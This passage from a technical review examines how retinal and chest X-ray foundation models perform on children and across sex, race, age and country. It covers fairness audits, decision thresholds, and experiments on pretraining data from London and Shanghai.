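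SABPI-Net, the team's own network, has a separate branch for fine detail such as vessels and edges. It beat every existing model on newborns by at least 2.2 points, so with this much data, a design suited to the task may matter more than the images used to pretrain the encoder.

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most cases of aggressive ROP, a form that needs urgent attention, because only 1.4% of the newborn images show it and almost 65% are normal. None of the seven existing models recognised more than 42% of the aggressive cases, and ConvNeXt-S recognised just 10% despite its overall accuracy of 92.8%. Some of these errors may be less dangerous than they look, since a model that labels aggressive ROP as ordinary ROP would still alert a doctor.

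### Older children

The most favourable result for RETFound comes from children at routine check-ups. In Ophthalmology Times' *ARVO 2026* (2026), Ibrahim Kanani describes an early-stage project at the Duke Eye Center that uses ultra-widefield images, which cover much more of the retina than a standard fundus photograph. The children were visiting a paediatrician or getting new glasses, and about 10% needed a referral to an ophthalmologist. RETFound did significantly better than a general-purpose vision model, and fine-tuning it on ultra-widefield images improved the results further. The interview includes no performance figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

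These children's images came from a type of camera that was new to RETFound, but their retinas were more like adults' than premature babies' retinas are. RETFound's success on these images suggests that a wider view alone need not cancel the benefit of adult pretraining. The comparison with the ROP studies is loose because the diseases, cameras and numbers of labelled images all differ.

Short-sightedness (myopia) would be a good test of adult-trained models on schoolchildren. As a child's eye grows too long, the retina stretches, which changes the shape of the optic disc and makes the vessels straighter. Similar changes occur in short-sighted adults, so an adult-trained encoder may already have features for them. Children can also be photographed with the same cameras as adults. *AI-Based Fully Automatic Analysis of Retinal Vascular Morphology in Pediatric High Myopia* (2024) describes 2,366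 images of children aged 1 to 17, taken with a standard 45-degree camera.

Recent myopia models have mostly been trained directly on images from children. *SpecF2M* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,966 images from seven primary schools, where the children were 8.2 years old on average. Its network estimated the main component of a child's glasses prescription with an average error of 0.71 dioptres, compared with 0.77 for the best of five general-purpose networks, none of which was a retinal foundation model. *Non-Invasive Estimation of Cycloplegic Refraction in Children from Color Fundus Photographs* (Wang and Shi, 2026) trained a conventional network on images from a collection of 37,523 and detected myopia with an AUROC of 0.933. *Deep Learning Prediction of Childhood Myopia Progression Using Fundus Image and Refraction Data* used 16,211 images from 3,048 schoolchildren to predict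 how their eyesight would change, with an average error of 0.32 dioptres per year.

These models show that fundus photographs of children contain useful information, but they don't show whether adult pretraining helps to extract it. Adding RETFound to any of the comparisons would be an easy way to find out. The four collections contain about 63,000 images, close to the 75,000 used to pretrain RETFound-Green. The Shenzhen newborn collection is more than twice that size. Children's images are scarce in public datasets, but hospitals and schools may already have enough to pretrain a model on children, if they could share them.

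Inherited retinal diseases often begin in childhood, and *Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence Models for Fundus Autofluorescence* describes an attempt to adapt RETFound to them. But adults have these diseases too, so only results broken down by age would show how well the model works for children.

### A new camera for the same age group

One way to separate the effect of the camera from that of age is to change the camera while still testing on infants. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based model for retinopathy of prematurity screening* (2025) reports such a test of a model trained on RetCam images. The researchers ran it on 4,411 images from the Phoenix ICON, which has a smaller field of view. The images came from 419 eye examinations of 66 Dutch infants born in 2021.

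| Target | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More-than-mild ROP | 82.0% (73.0–89.0) | 77.0% (68.1–84.4) |
| Type 1 ROP, which needs treatment | 100% (94.7–100) | 72.4% (64.4–79.5) |

The researchers concluded that the model worked about as well as it did with RetCam images. It detected every infant who needed treatment but flagged more than a quarter of the cases without type 1 ROP. With the new camera, the automatic quality check rejected every image in 60 of the 419 examinations (14.3%). Those babies would need new photographs or an examination by an ophthalmologist.

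The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis seems to have counted repeat visits by the same infant as separate cases, and repeat visits add less information than new infants would. A sensitivity of 82.0% with an interval of 73.0% to 89.0% corresponds to 82 detections in 100 cases, and both rows of the table imply about 213 cases in total, but there were only 66 infants.

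Even so, the result is some evidence that a model trained on newborns can handle a moderate change of camera. The change from the tabletop cameras used for adults to a RetCam is much larger, so the camera could still explain part of RETFound's difficulty with ROP.

### OCT

All the foundation model tests above used images of the retina's surface, so they don't show how well such models perform on children's OCT scans. RETFound's separate OCT model could do better or worse on children than its fundus model. *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models* (2026) says that two newer versions, DINOv2-RETFound and DINOv3-RETFound, were trained on RETFound's fundus photographs. It also describes MIRAGE, a model that combines OCT with another type of retinal scan.

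Direct tests of OCT foundation models on children are hard to find, but that is not evidence that the models fail. Because schoolchildren's maculas are only slightly thinner than adults', an adult-trained encoder may represent them quite well, although a classifier trained on adults could still mistake normal thinness for disease.

Burt and colleagues developed an automated way to measure the stage of retinopathy of prematurity (ROP) in premature babies using ultra-widefield OCT. They built on earlier work in which a thicker ridge at the edge of the vessels corresponded to a higher stage. Adult scans of the macula don't show this ridge. Comparing RETFound's OCT encoder with an ImageNet encoder on these infant scans would test whether adult pretraining helps with a structure that adults don't have.

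## Audits by sex, ethnicity, age and country

Most audits of medical imaging models compare groups of adults. They usually cover sex and race, and sometimes age, and most of the research is on chest X-rays (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025, *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging*). These audits can't show how well a model works for children. But they include far more patients and encoders than studies of children do, so they give a better idea of what causes gaps between groups.

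### An early audit of a chest X-ray model

In 2023, Glocker and colleagues audited a chest X-ray foundation model from Google. Its developers had pretrained it on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, teaching it to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Outside researchers could send it an image and receive the features but could not change the encoder.

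The audit used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, of 42,884 Asian, Black and White patients with a mean age of 63. Glocker and colleagues trained three classifiers on the model's features and compared them with a DenseNet-121 that had learned directly from the same CheXpert X-rays. To find out whether the features differed by sex and race, they took these steps:

1. They ran the test X-rays through both networks and collected the features.
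2. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most. The first three directions mainly separated sick patients from healthy ones.
3. They drew 1,000 patients from each racial group and compared two groups at a time along each direction, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D = max |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|. Here F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the shares of each group that lie below the point t.

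The 12 comparisons covered four pairs of groups (one by sex and three by race) along three directions. The foundation model showed a significant difference in ten of them, and the DenseNet in four. Some of these differences may be small, because with 1,000 patients in each group, a D of about 0.06 is significant before any correction for multiple tests.

Some groups also had worse results. Glocker and colleagues measured performance with the Youden index (sensitivity minus the false-positive rate). Compared with each classifier's average across groups, the index was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on the label "no finding" and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). These are relative changes, so an 11% drop would lower an index of 0.60 to about 0.53. They concluded that the model might be unsafe for clinical use.

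The comparison with the DenseNet doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The whole DenseNet was fine-tuned on CheXpert's labels, which tends to remove information that doesn't help predict them, while the foundation model's encoder was frozen. Some of the difference between the two could therefore come from using fine-tuning for one and linear probing for the other.

The Youden index also combines two problems, poor ranking of patients and a threshold that suits one group badly. For the invented heart classifier described earlier, the index would be 0.79 in adults and 0.31 in young children, even though the classifier ranks patients equally well in both groups. Glocker and colleagues found similar disparities in AUROC, which a threshold can't explain, but later work on the same collection casts doubt on how general that result is.

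### Six models with fine-tuning

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) removed one of these problems by fine-tuning every encoder. They used the same CheXpert sample to compare six models, three pretrained on everyday photographs and three on chest X-rays. Their "fairness gap" is the best group's mean AUROC over 14 labels minus the worst group's. They resampled the test images so that each disease was equally common in every group.

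Models pretrained on X-rays had higher overall AUROCs than models pretrained on photographs, but larger gaps by sex and race. All six models did worse on women than on men. One of the X-ray models, a masked autoencoder, had an even larger gap by race than a network with no pretraining. The X-ray models tended to do better on White and Asian patients, while the models pretrained on photographs tended to do better on Black patients.

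Khan and colleagues suggest that masked pretraining is especially sensitive to imbalance in the images. CheXpert's patients are 78% White, 15% Asian and 7% Black. But more X-rays from similarly unbalanced collections made the gaps smaller:

| X-rays used to pretrain the masked autoencoder | AUROC | Gap by sex | Gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.800 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
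| Both | 0.814 | 0.013 | 0.028 |

Each gap changes by only 0.003 from the top row to the bottom. Chance produces a gap between the best and worst groups even when a model works equally well for everyone, because the gap can never be negative. Later researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a race gap of 0.033 for a typical single finding in CheXpert. Averaging over 14 labels should reduce that figure, but probably not by enough to make a change of 0.003 meaningful.

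### RETFound in Brazil

Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* that none of RETFound's training images come from South America. They fine-tuned the model to detect diabetic retinopathy in BRSET, a Brazilian collection of fundus photographs. Only 6.4% of BRSET's patients have the disease, so they used a subset of 1,416 images from 1,097 patients, half with retinopathy. They trained on 60% of the subset, tested on 30%, and repeated the training with fewer labelled images.

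| Training images (approximate) | AUROC, RETFound | Gap by age | Gap by sex | AUROC, same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.917 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.653 |
| 640 | 0.865 | 0.164 | 0.006 | 0.631 |
| 425 | 0.813 | 0.139 | 0.002 | 0.628 |
| 210 | 0.689 | 0.240 | Under 0.001 | 0.607 |
| 85 | 0.536 | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.567 |

With all the training images, RETFound had much smaller gaps than the network without pretraining, whose gaps were 0.223 by age and 0.118 by sex. RETFound's AUROC was at least 0.85 in every age band, so its gaps were not small because it performed poorly for everyone. With a quarter of the images, its age gap more than tripled. With 85 images, the gap shrank again, but the model was close to guessing for all patients.

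This is a plausible warning for hospitals with few labelled images, because a random sample of 210 images may include almost no patients from the smallest age bands. Queiroz and colleagues also make this point and suggest sampling a fixed share from each group instead.

The results are too noisy to support a stronger conclusion. The test set has about 425 images, and 57% of the subset comes from patients aged 51 to 75, which leaves about 180 test images for the other three bands (0–25, 26–50 and 76–100). If a band had 20 images with the disease and 20 without, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.85 would be about ±0.12. The network without pretraining is also a weak baseline, because 850 images are far too few to train such a large network from scratch. An encoder pretrained on everyday photographs would have been a better baseline for measuring what the retinal images contributed.

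### Similar gaps in 34 encoders

In *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, Zoellin, Merk and György (2026) found that encoders with very different pretraining have similar performance gaps between groups. They compared 34 encoders on 39 tasks from 21 public collections of eye images. One encoder had no pretraining, and the others were pretrained on retinal images, everyday photographs, chest X-rays or microscope slides of tissue. Pretraining on retinal images gave no overall advantage. After fine-tuning, Virchow, which was pretrained only on tissue slides, had the best average rank.

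Zoellin and colleagues compared each encoder's accuracy between groups in datasets that record sex or age. Encoders that did better on men generally also did better on women, and the gap between the sexes stayed about the same from one encoder to the next. The same was true of patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over.

RETFound and Virchow had similar gaps, although RETFound was pretrained mostly on images from older people with diabetes and Virchow's pretraining included no eye images. If the patients in the pretraining images had caused the gaps, the two models' gaps should have been quite different. The similarity suggests a cause shared by all the encoders, such as the labelled images or the test patients.

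One such cause could be how common the disease is in each group. Zoellin and colleagues measured accuracy, which tends to be higher in a group where few people have the disease, because a model that labelled everyone healthy would usually be right. In the benchmark, the encoders were more accurate for women, who are also the majority in these collections. Women make up 62% of BRSET but only 44% of Queiroz and colleagues' balanced subset, in which half the images show diabetic retinopathy. This suggests the disease is less common among the women in BRSET than among the men, which alone could make a model appear more accurate for women.

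The benchmark does not compare ethnic groups, and splitting patients at age 60 is too coarse to reveal a problem in the very old or the young. The benchmark provides good evidence that changing the encoder won't fix the gaps it measured, but weaker evidence about whether those gaps reflect real differences in how well the models detect disease.

### Ranking or threshold

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these audits, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, and looked at AUROC and error rates separately. They used 702,206 chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal images from ten public datasets. For chest X-rays, they trained 117 linear probes, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. Each probe had a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in a validation set.

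For each measure, the gap is the highest group value minus the lowest. To work out how large a gap chance would produce, Lotfinia and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples of patients, keeping all of a patient's images together, and measured how far each group's result moved from its original value. They then counted how many of the 117 probes had a larger gap than chance could plausibly explain:

| Groups compared | Probes with a significant AUROC gap | Probes with a significant gap in false-positive rate |
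|---|---|---|
| Race, all hospitals pooled | 40 | 117 |
| Race, MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 107 |
| Race, CheXpert only | 0 | 54 |
| Sex, all hospitals pooled | 28 | 106 |
| Sex, MIMIC-CXR only | 0 | 93 |
| Sex, CheXpert only | 0 | 55 |
| Age, within hospitals | 64 | 116 |
| Insurance, within hospitals | 59 | 116 |
| Insurance, within hospitals and age bands | 0 | 18 |

The AUROC gaps by race disappeared when the team analyzed each hospital separately. All the Hispanic patients in the test came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients from CheXpert, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of two hospitals.

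The gaps in false-positive rate remained. For a typical probe in MIMIC-CXR, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false positives per 100 disease-free X-rays than the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the difference was 6. Many of these gaps persisted when the team also compared patients of similar age whose X-rays used the same view.

A low false-positive rate can come with more missed disease. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical probe had a false-positive rate of 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, but it also detected only 50% of the Hispanic patients' cases, compared with 70% of the White patients'. The probes gave Hispanic patients lower scores overall, so using the same threshold for everyone led to fewer false positives and more missed disease among them. The differences in sensitivity by race were not significant in either hospital, probably because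 far fewer X-rays show a given disease than don't. In most of the probes, though, groups with fewer false positives tended to have more missed cases.

The results by sex were similar. Within a single collection, AUROC differed significantly between men and women only in PadChest, in eight of 54 probes. Seven of those eight were for an enlarged heart, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

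For age, however, more than half the probes ranked patients significantly more accurately in some adult bands than in others within the same hospital, so a new threshold would not fully close the gap. The results for race and sex are therefore a poor guide to what to expect in children.

In a test of glaucoma detection on retinal images from 3,000 patients, eight encoders, including RETFound, showed no significant gap by race, ethnicity or sex on any measure. Differences in AUROC by age weren't significant either, but the typical gap in false-positive rate between age bands was 42 percentage points.

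The test could miss fairly large gaps. An AUROC gap by race typically had to exceed 0.082 in MIMIC-CXR, or 0.077 in the retinal test, to be distinguishable from chance. When Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to one group's scores to create a gap of about 0.04, their test detected it only a quarter of the time. Gaps of the size that Khan and colleagues reported could therefore exist in these data undetected.

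The audit also gives a reason to doubt some older findings. The CheXpert sample that Glocker and Khan used has about three X-rays per patient, which can make chance differences look significant. To measure this effect, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they used a test that treated every X-ray as independent, 52% of the gaps in false-positive rate were still significant. When they used a test that resampled patients, 5% were significant, which is the rate expected by chance.

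The same pattern appears in earlier studies. When the team applied an approximate version of their test to nine published studies, at most one of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false-positive rate. Human dermatologists showed the same pattern in one of those studies.

### Information about sex and race in the features

Glocker and colleagues' feature tests, and many later studies, show that encoders capture sex and race, but a classifier doesn't necessarily use this information.

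Take an encoder with only two features: d, which measures signs of disease, and s, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. Anyone with access to the features can read off a patient's sex perfectly. Whether it affects the diagnosis depends on the classifier's weights:

- With the score d + 0 × s, sex has no effect, although the encoder still captures it.
- With the score d + 0.3 × s, every man's score is 0.3 higher. The ranking within each sex stays the same, so AUROC does too, but men have more false alarms and fewer missed cases.
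- If the encoder measures d less precisely in women, AUROC is lower for women even with the score d + 0 × s, and even if someone deletes s altogether.

Testing only whether the features predict sex can't distinguish these cases. What Lotfinia and colleagues found for race matches the second case, but it would also match a group whose disease-free patients have more of some other illness that raises d. Real features rarely separate so neatly. Glocker and colleagues found group differences along the same directions that separate sick from healthy patients, which is more worrying than finding them elsewhere. But groups can differ there because their disease differs in severity. Glocker and colleagues write that bias in the features is not necessarily a problem, which is why they also measured performance.

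Marzyeh Ghassemi's group at MIT argues that models may use "demographic shortcuts" that lead to wrong results for women and Black patients. EMJ's *AI Model Bias in Diagnostic Medical Imaging* reports that the models best at predicting a patient's race also had the largest diagnostic gaps. We would expect this if the models relied on race, but it is a correlation across models, and something else, such as how each was trained, could affect both race prediction and the diagnostic gaps.

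A better test is to change how much demographic information an encoder learns and see whether the gap changes too. Lotfinia and colleagues came close when they pretrained encoders on X-rays paired with radiology reports. In some runs they deleted words for sex and race, and any age written in digits, from the reports. In others they added a sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age band. The typical race gap in false-positive rate was 9 per 100 without the demographic words and 10 per 100 with the extra sentence. Emphasising demographics in the text made little difference to this gap, but the encoders may have captured sex and race in both cases, because deleting words doesn't remove the visible differences between bodies.

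### Pretraining, labels or test patients

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned their models again on a dataset with equal numbers from each group. This reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them, and they attribute most of the remainder to pretraining. However, a gap could also remain because one group's cases are harder to diagnose or its labels are less accurate. Their comparison between encoders is better evidence that pretraining matters, because they tested every encoder on the same patients. Larger gaps after pretraining on X-rays than on photographs would show an effect of pretraining, but the differences they found may be due to chance.

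Lotfinia and colleagues' results point the other way. They pretrained 22 encoders of their own, some of them on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial category, and also tested a network with random weights. The typical race gap in false-positive rate hardly varied:

| Encoder | Typical gap per 100 disease-free X-rays |
|---|---|
| Nine public encoders | 9.2 |
| Their own, with the hospital's usual mix of patients | 8.9 |
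| Their own, with equal numbers from each racial category | 9.6 |
| Random weights, no pretraining | 9.3 |

A network with random weights has had no pretraining, so its performance gap between groups must come from the labelled X-rays, the classifier or the test patients. This result is the strongest evidence in the dispute, but it applies only to linear probes. With fine-tuning, an encoder's pretraining might affect the groups differently.

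The labelled data could contribute to these gaps if a disease is more common in one group, because a classifier can learn to score that whole group higher. Labels may also be wrong more often for some patients. Lotfinia and colleagues counted an X-ray as free of a finding if the report did not mention it, so if radiologists left out minor findings more often for one group, more of that group's correct detections would count as false alarms. In BRSET, RETFound's age gap changed with the number of labelled images, although the encoder's starting weights and the test set stayed the same. Unless the change was noise, this also suggests that the labelled data matter.

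The mix of test patients also affects the measured gaps, as the pooled hospitals show. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which balancing the test patients by race, age and disease prevalence reduced some of the gaps in error rates. They also cite a study by Lotter, who narrowed a gap in missed diagnoses between racial groups by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. A hospital can use this approach without knowing a patient's race.

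For race and sex, most of the evidence suggests that the encoder is not the cause of the performance gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that a hospital that finds a gap check its threshold before paying for a new model, although they did not test whether group-specific thresholds would work. Age may be an exception. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models using two large fundus cohorts* compared two encoders on the same patients and found that the one pretrained on younger patients did better on people under 40 and worse on those over 70.

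### The countries in these audits

Much of this evidence comes from a few American hospitals. Glocker, Khan and Lotfinia all used CheXpert. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues used three public collections, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and NEATX, to audit six models that learned from images and text. Lotfinia and colleagues' comparisons by sex also cover Spain and Vietnam, but only two of the six chest X-ray collections in their audit record race, and both are American.

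The Brazilian test shows that RETFound can reach a high AUROC in a country missing from its pretraining data, at least after fine-tuning on several hundred local images. BRSET records patients' nationality but not their ethnicity, and every patient is Brazilian, so the test can't be used to check whether the model works equally well across Brazil's ethnic groups.

None of these audits compares patient groups in Africa or South Asia, so it is unclear whether gaps within hospitals there follow the same pattern.

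## Experiments that change who is in the pretraining data

The best evidence that the choice of pretraining patients affects a model's results comes from two sets of retinal encoders, one pretrained on photographs from London and the other on photographs from Shanghai. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the Shanghai encoders, whose pretraining patients were younger, did better than the London encoders on adults under 40 and worse on people over 70. The sex and ethnicity of the pretraining patients made no consistent difference.

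### What a causal claim requires

Most comparisons between encoders change several things at once. In the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues, RAD-DINO did much better than DINOv2 on children, but RAD-DINO is DINOv2 with extra training on chest X-rays, so the comparison shows the effect of more training on a different type of image, not of different patients. In Engelmann and Bernabeu's tests on premature babies, RETFound-Green was better than RETFound at staging ROP. RETFound was trained on 12 times as many photographs with about 400 times as much computing, and the two also differ in network size and training task. Any of these differences could explain the result.

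To test whether the choice of pretraining patients affects performance, researchers need to compare encoders that differ only in their pretraining images. If everything else is the same, including the starting weights and the test patients, any difference in the results must come from those images or from chance in training.

Even then, two image collections can differ in many ways. If one has younger patients and was also taken with different cameras, the experiment shows that the choice of collection matters, but not whether age is the reason.

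### The London and Shanghai collections

The London photographs come from a research database of 353,157 people who attended Moorfields Eye Hospital between 2008 and 2018. The Shanghai photographs come from a diabetes prevention programme that gave health checks to 79,284 people between 2015 and 2022. Zhou and colleagues drew 904,170 photographs at random from each source, the same number they had used for the original RETFound in 2023.

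| | Moorfields | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 68.9 | 47.3 |
| Under 40 | 1.5% | 27.9% |
| 40 to 70 | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Over 70 | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Women | 52.8% | 36.8% |
| Ethnicity | 46% White, 19% Asian, 9% Black, 26% mixed, other or not reported | All Chinese |
| Main cameras | Topcon 3DOCT-2000SA and FD-OCT, Zeiss CIRRUS | Topcon TRC-NW300 and TRC-NW400 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 8.7% | 1.4% |
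| Diabetic macular oedema | 3.0% | 0.08% |
| Ischaemic stroke | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The Moorfields set has about 14,000 photographs of people under 40, and the Shanghai set has about 252,000. For people over 70, Moorfields has about 468,000 photographs and Shanghai has about 33,000.

The team pretrained two encoders on each collection. One used the masked autoencoder, with the original RETFound's masking ratio and number of passes. The other used DINOv2's self-distillation method, with 100 passes. Each encoder took about 16 days to train on four processors. The team used standard settings without much tuning, so they were less likely to favour one collection by accident.

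They then adapted each encoder by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, five times each with different random seeds. At each site, the tasks were to grade diabetic retinopathy into five stages, sort diabetic macular oedema (swelling of the central retina) into three categories, and predict whether a patient would have an ischaemic stroke within three years. No patient in these tests had contributed pretraining images. The team also used six public collections of eye photographs from several countries.

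### Overall results

Two pretraining methods, two forms of adaptation and 12 tasks make 48 comparisons between a Moorfields encoder and its Shanghai counterpart. Most showed no significant difference in AUROC:

| Source of the test images | Comparisons | Moorfields significantly better | Shanghai significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Moorfields | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Six public collections | 24 | 3 | 3 |

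The Moorfields encoders did as well on Shanghai patients as encoders pretrained on Shanghai photographs, despite differences in age, ethnicity and camera. This suggests that an encoder from another country can be a good starting point for a hospital that has local labelled images to adapt it.

These tests could still have missed modest differences. With five runs per encoder and a correction for 24 tests, a difference must be nearly three times the typical variation between runs to pass the correction's strictest step. If AUROC typically varied by 0.01 between runs, the difference would have to be about 0.03.

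Neither collection was consistently better for pretraining when the encoders were tested on public data. On MESSIDOR2, a French set of diabetic eye photographs, the Shanghai encoder did better after masked pretraining and the Moorfields encoder did better after self-distillation, both with fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found that, with each method, MESSIDOR2's features were closer to those of the collection used to pretrain the better encoder. But a similar comparison did not explain the result on another public collection, so the distance between two collections' features is only a rough guide to how well an encoder will transfer.

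An earlier preprint by the team, *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models*, reported that in about a third of tasks, encoders did significantly better on data resembling their pretraining data. In the published paper, an encoder had a significant advantage at its own site in only three of 24 comparisons. Different tasks or a stricter correction for multiple tests could explain the difference.

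All three differences were in stroke prediction at Moorfields. Zhou and colleagues suggest that stroke prediction depends on subtle changes in the vessels and optic disc, while diabetic eye disease produces distinct lesions that are easier to recognise in unfamiliar photographs. They recommend using a locally pretrained encoder for tasks like stroke prediction when one is available.

That recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. If local pretraining were the explanation, the Shanghai encoders should have been better at predicting stroke in Shanghai, and they were not. The Moorfields collection has more than twice the rate of stroke and many more old people, so it may be a better source of features for this task. The paper also gives I23–I24 as the diagnostic codes for stroke at Moorfields, which is probably a typing error, because in the international classification those codes are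 for heart conditions and ischaemic stroke is I63.

### Results by age, sex and ethnicity

The team compared patient groups using 10,014 Moorfields images labelled for the two diabetic eye conditions. The encoders had not differed significantly overall on these tasks, so differences within age groups would not just reflect one encoder being better for everyone.

With a linear probe for detecting diabetic retinopathy, the Shanghai encoder's AUROC was 0.073 higher than the Moorfields encoder's in patients under 40 and 0.047 lower in patients over 70 (p < 0.01 for both). The two encoders performed similarly in patients between 40 and 70. AUROC was averaged over the five stages of the disease, so in the younger group the Shanghai encoder correctly ranked about seven more of every hundred pairs of patients, on average.

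A useful way to combine these results is to subtract one difference from the other:

age effect = (Shanghai − Moorfields, under 40) − (Shanghai − Moorfields, over 70)

= 0.073 − (−0.047) = 0.120

The subtraction removes anything that makes one encoder better or worse by the same amount at every age. For example, the test photographs come from Moorfields, so unfamiliar cameras might lower the Shanghai encoder's AUROC by 0.02 in every age group. Both brackets would then be 0.02 too low, and the error would cancel. A difference between the collections can produce the 0.120 only if it affects young and old patients differently.

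The pattern held across both diseases, both pretraining methods and both forms of adaptation. These eight comparisons are weaker evidence than eight separate experiments because they involve only two pairs of encoders and many of the same patients.

Sex and ethnicity showed no such pattern. Only 36.8% of the Shanghai photographs were of women, but the Shanghai encoder did better on women in some tests of macular oedema. Its pretraining data came only from Chinese patients, yet its AUROC for macular oedema in White patients was 0.111 higher than the Moorfields encoder's. In one test of diabetic retinopathy, the Moorfields encoder did better on Asian patients, which is less surprising given that very few of the Asian patients in the Moorfields collection were Chinese.

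For White patients, the difference was 0.111 in favour of the encoder pretrained without them, which is larger than the 0.073 difference in younger patients. Differences this large can therefore arise for reasons other than how well pretraining covered a group, so the size of the age effect alone does not show that coverage caused it. The case for age depends on the direction being the same in every test.

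To look for an anatomical reason, Zhou and colleagues measured the fractal dimension of the retina's vessels, which describes how densely they branch, and found that it differed significantly between age groups. The difference remained among Asian women alone (p = 0.004 for arteries and 0.0005 for veins). Under similar controls, ethnic groups did not differ significantly on the anatomical measures, and the sexes differed only in their veins. The encoders' features also separated age groups more clearly than sexes or ethnic groups.

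They conclude that a demographic trait is likely to matter in pretraining if it visibly changes the image. The results fit this explanation, but with only three traits it is a hypothesis. It would predict a large effect for premature babies, whose retinas have a growing edge that adult retinas lack, and a smaller effect for schoolchildren.

### Explanations other than age

The Shanghai encoders may have performed poorly on old patients because of cataracts or other eye diseases rather than normal ageing. Cataracts are common in old age and make photographs hazy. The Moorfields encoders were probably trained on many hazy photographs, while the Shanghai encoders were probably trained on far fewer because their data came from health checks with few people over 70.

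The results in younger patients are harder to explain this way, but disease could still play a part. People under 40 who attend an eye hospital usually have something wrong with their eyes, while many who attend a health check do not. The Shanghai encoders were pretrained on photographs of many more healthy young retinas, which could help them detect early damage from diabetes. If so, adding photographs of young people from a hospital clinic might help less than adding those from routine check-ups.

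Chance variation in pretraining could also explain the result. The five random seeds changed the adaptation, but each encoder was pretrained only once. The p-values therefore reflect how stable the results are across repeated adaptations of the same encoder, not across repeated pretraining runs. The pattern was similar under both pretraining methods, which makes chance less likely to explain the whole result.

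The p-values also don't account for the choice of test patients. In Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* (2021), a form completed for the preprint, the team reports setting aside 30% of labelled images for testing. If it did the same here, the three age groups shared about 3,000 test images. Testing both encoders on the same patients removes some of the uncertainty, but a different sample of young patients could still give a gap larger or smaller than 0.073.

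Researchers could separate age from most of these alternatives using the Shanghai collection alone. It has about 252,000 photographs of people under 40 and 619,000 of people aged 40 to 70, enough to pretrain two encoders, one per age group, on 250,000 photographs each. The cameras, setting and ethnicity would be nearly the same for both. Disease would be more common in the older group, but researchers could limit both sets to healthy eyes.

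### Adding synthetic photographs of younger eyes

Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the Moorfields collection's shortage of young people:

1. They adapted Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, to retinal photographs. Its training set was 200,000 Shanghai photographs of people under 40, each with the person's age.
2. They generated 300,000 synthetic photographs with the same spread of ages.
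3. They combined these with 604,170 real Moorfields photographs, chosen at random, to keep the total at 904,170.
4. They pretrained a new encoder on the mixture by self-distillation and compared it with the Moorfields encoder that used the same method.

The share of images representing people under 40 rose from 1.5% to about 34%.

The new encoder was significantly better at detecting diabetic retinopathy in the young group, both after fine-tuning (p = 0.02) and after linear probing (p = 0.033), with p-values corrected for multiple tests. The team did not report a significant improvement for macular oedema in this group. Overall performance stayed about the same except for macular oedema at Moorfields and diabetic retinopathy on MESSIDOR2.

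The result is useful whether or not age is the cause. When the team replaced a third of the real photographs with synthetic ones, the encoder improved for an under-represented group without a general loss of accuracy. A hospital that cannot share its patients' photographs might be able to share an image generator instead. Sharing generators is also part of the plan for Global RETFound.

The experiment is less convincing as a test of the effect of age. The generator was trained only on Shanghai photographs, so the synthetic images probably also reproduce the look of Shanghai's cameras and the features of mostly healthy Chinese eyes. Greater variety of any kind might improve an encoder, but variety in cameras should help patients of all ages, and the reported gains were in the young.

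A simple control would be to generate another 300,000 photographs from older Shanghai patients and repeat the experiment. If those images helped young Moorfields patients just as much, age would not explain the benefit. The team acknowledges that the generator may not always follow the requested age, but all its training images came from people under 40, so the generated images should still broadly resemble young eyes.

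Chance could more easily explain this result than that of the main experiment. The experiment used only one new encoder and one pretraining method, and its p-value of 0.033 is not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. A second pretraining run on the same mixture would be a valuable check on the result.

### From young adults to children

The youngest group in these experiments includes everyone under 40. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for children, and a health-check programme for diabetes probably includes few of them. The experiments therefore show that patients' ages in the pretraining data can matter among adults, which makes it more plausible that a shortage of children matters too.

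The effect on children could be larger or smaller than 0.073. Newborns' retinas differ from older adults' retinas much more than a 35-year-old's do, which suggests a larger effect. But the Shanghai collection had about 18 times as many photographs of people under 40, and a much smaller change, such as raising the share of children from 1% to 2%, might do very little.

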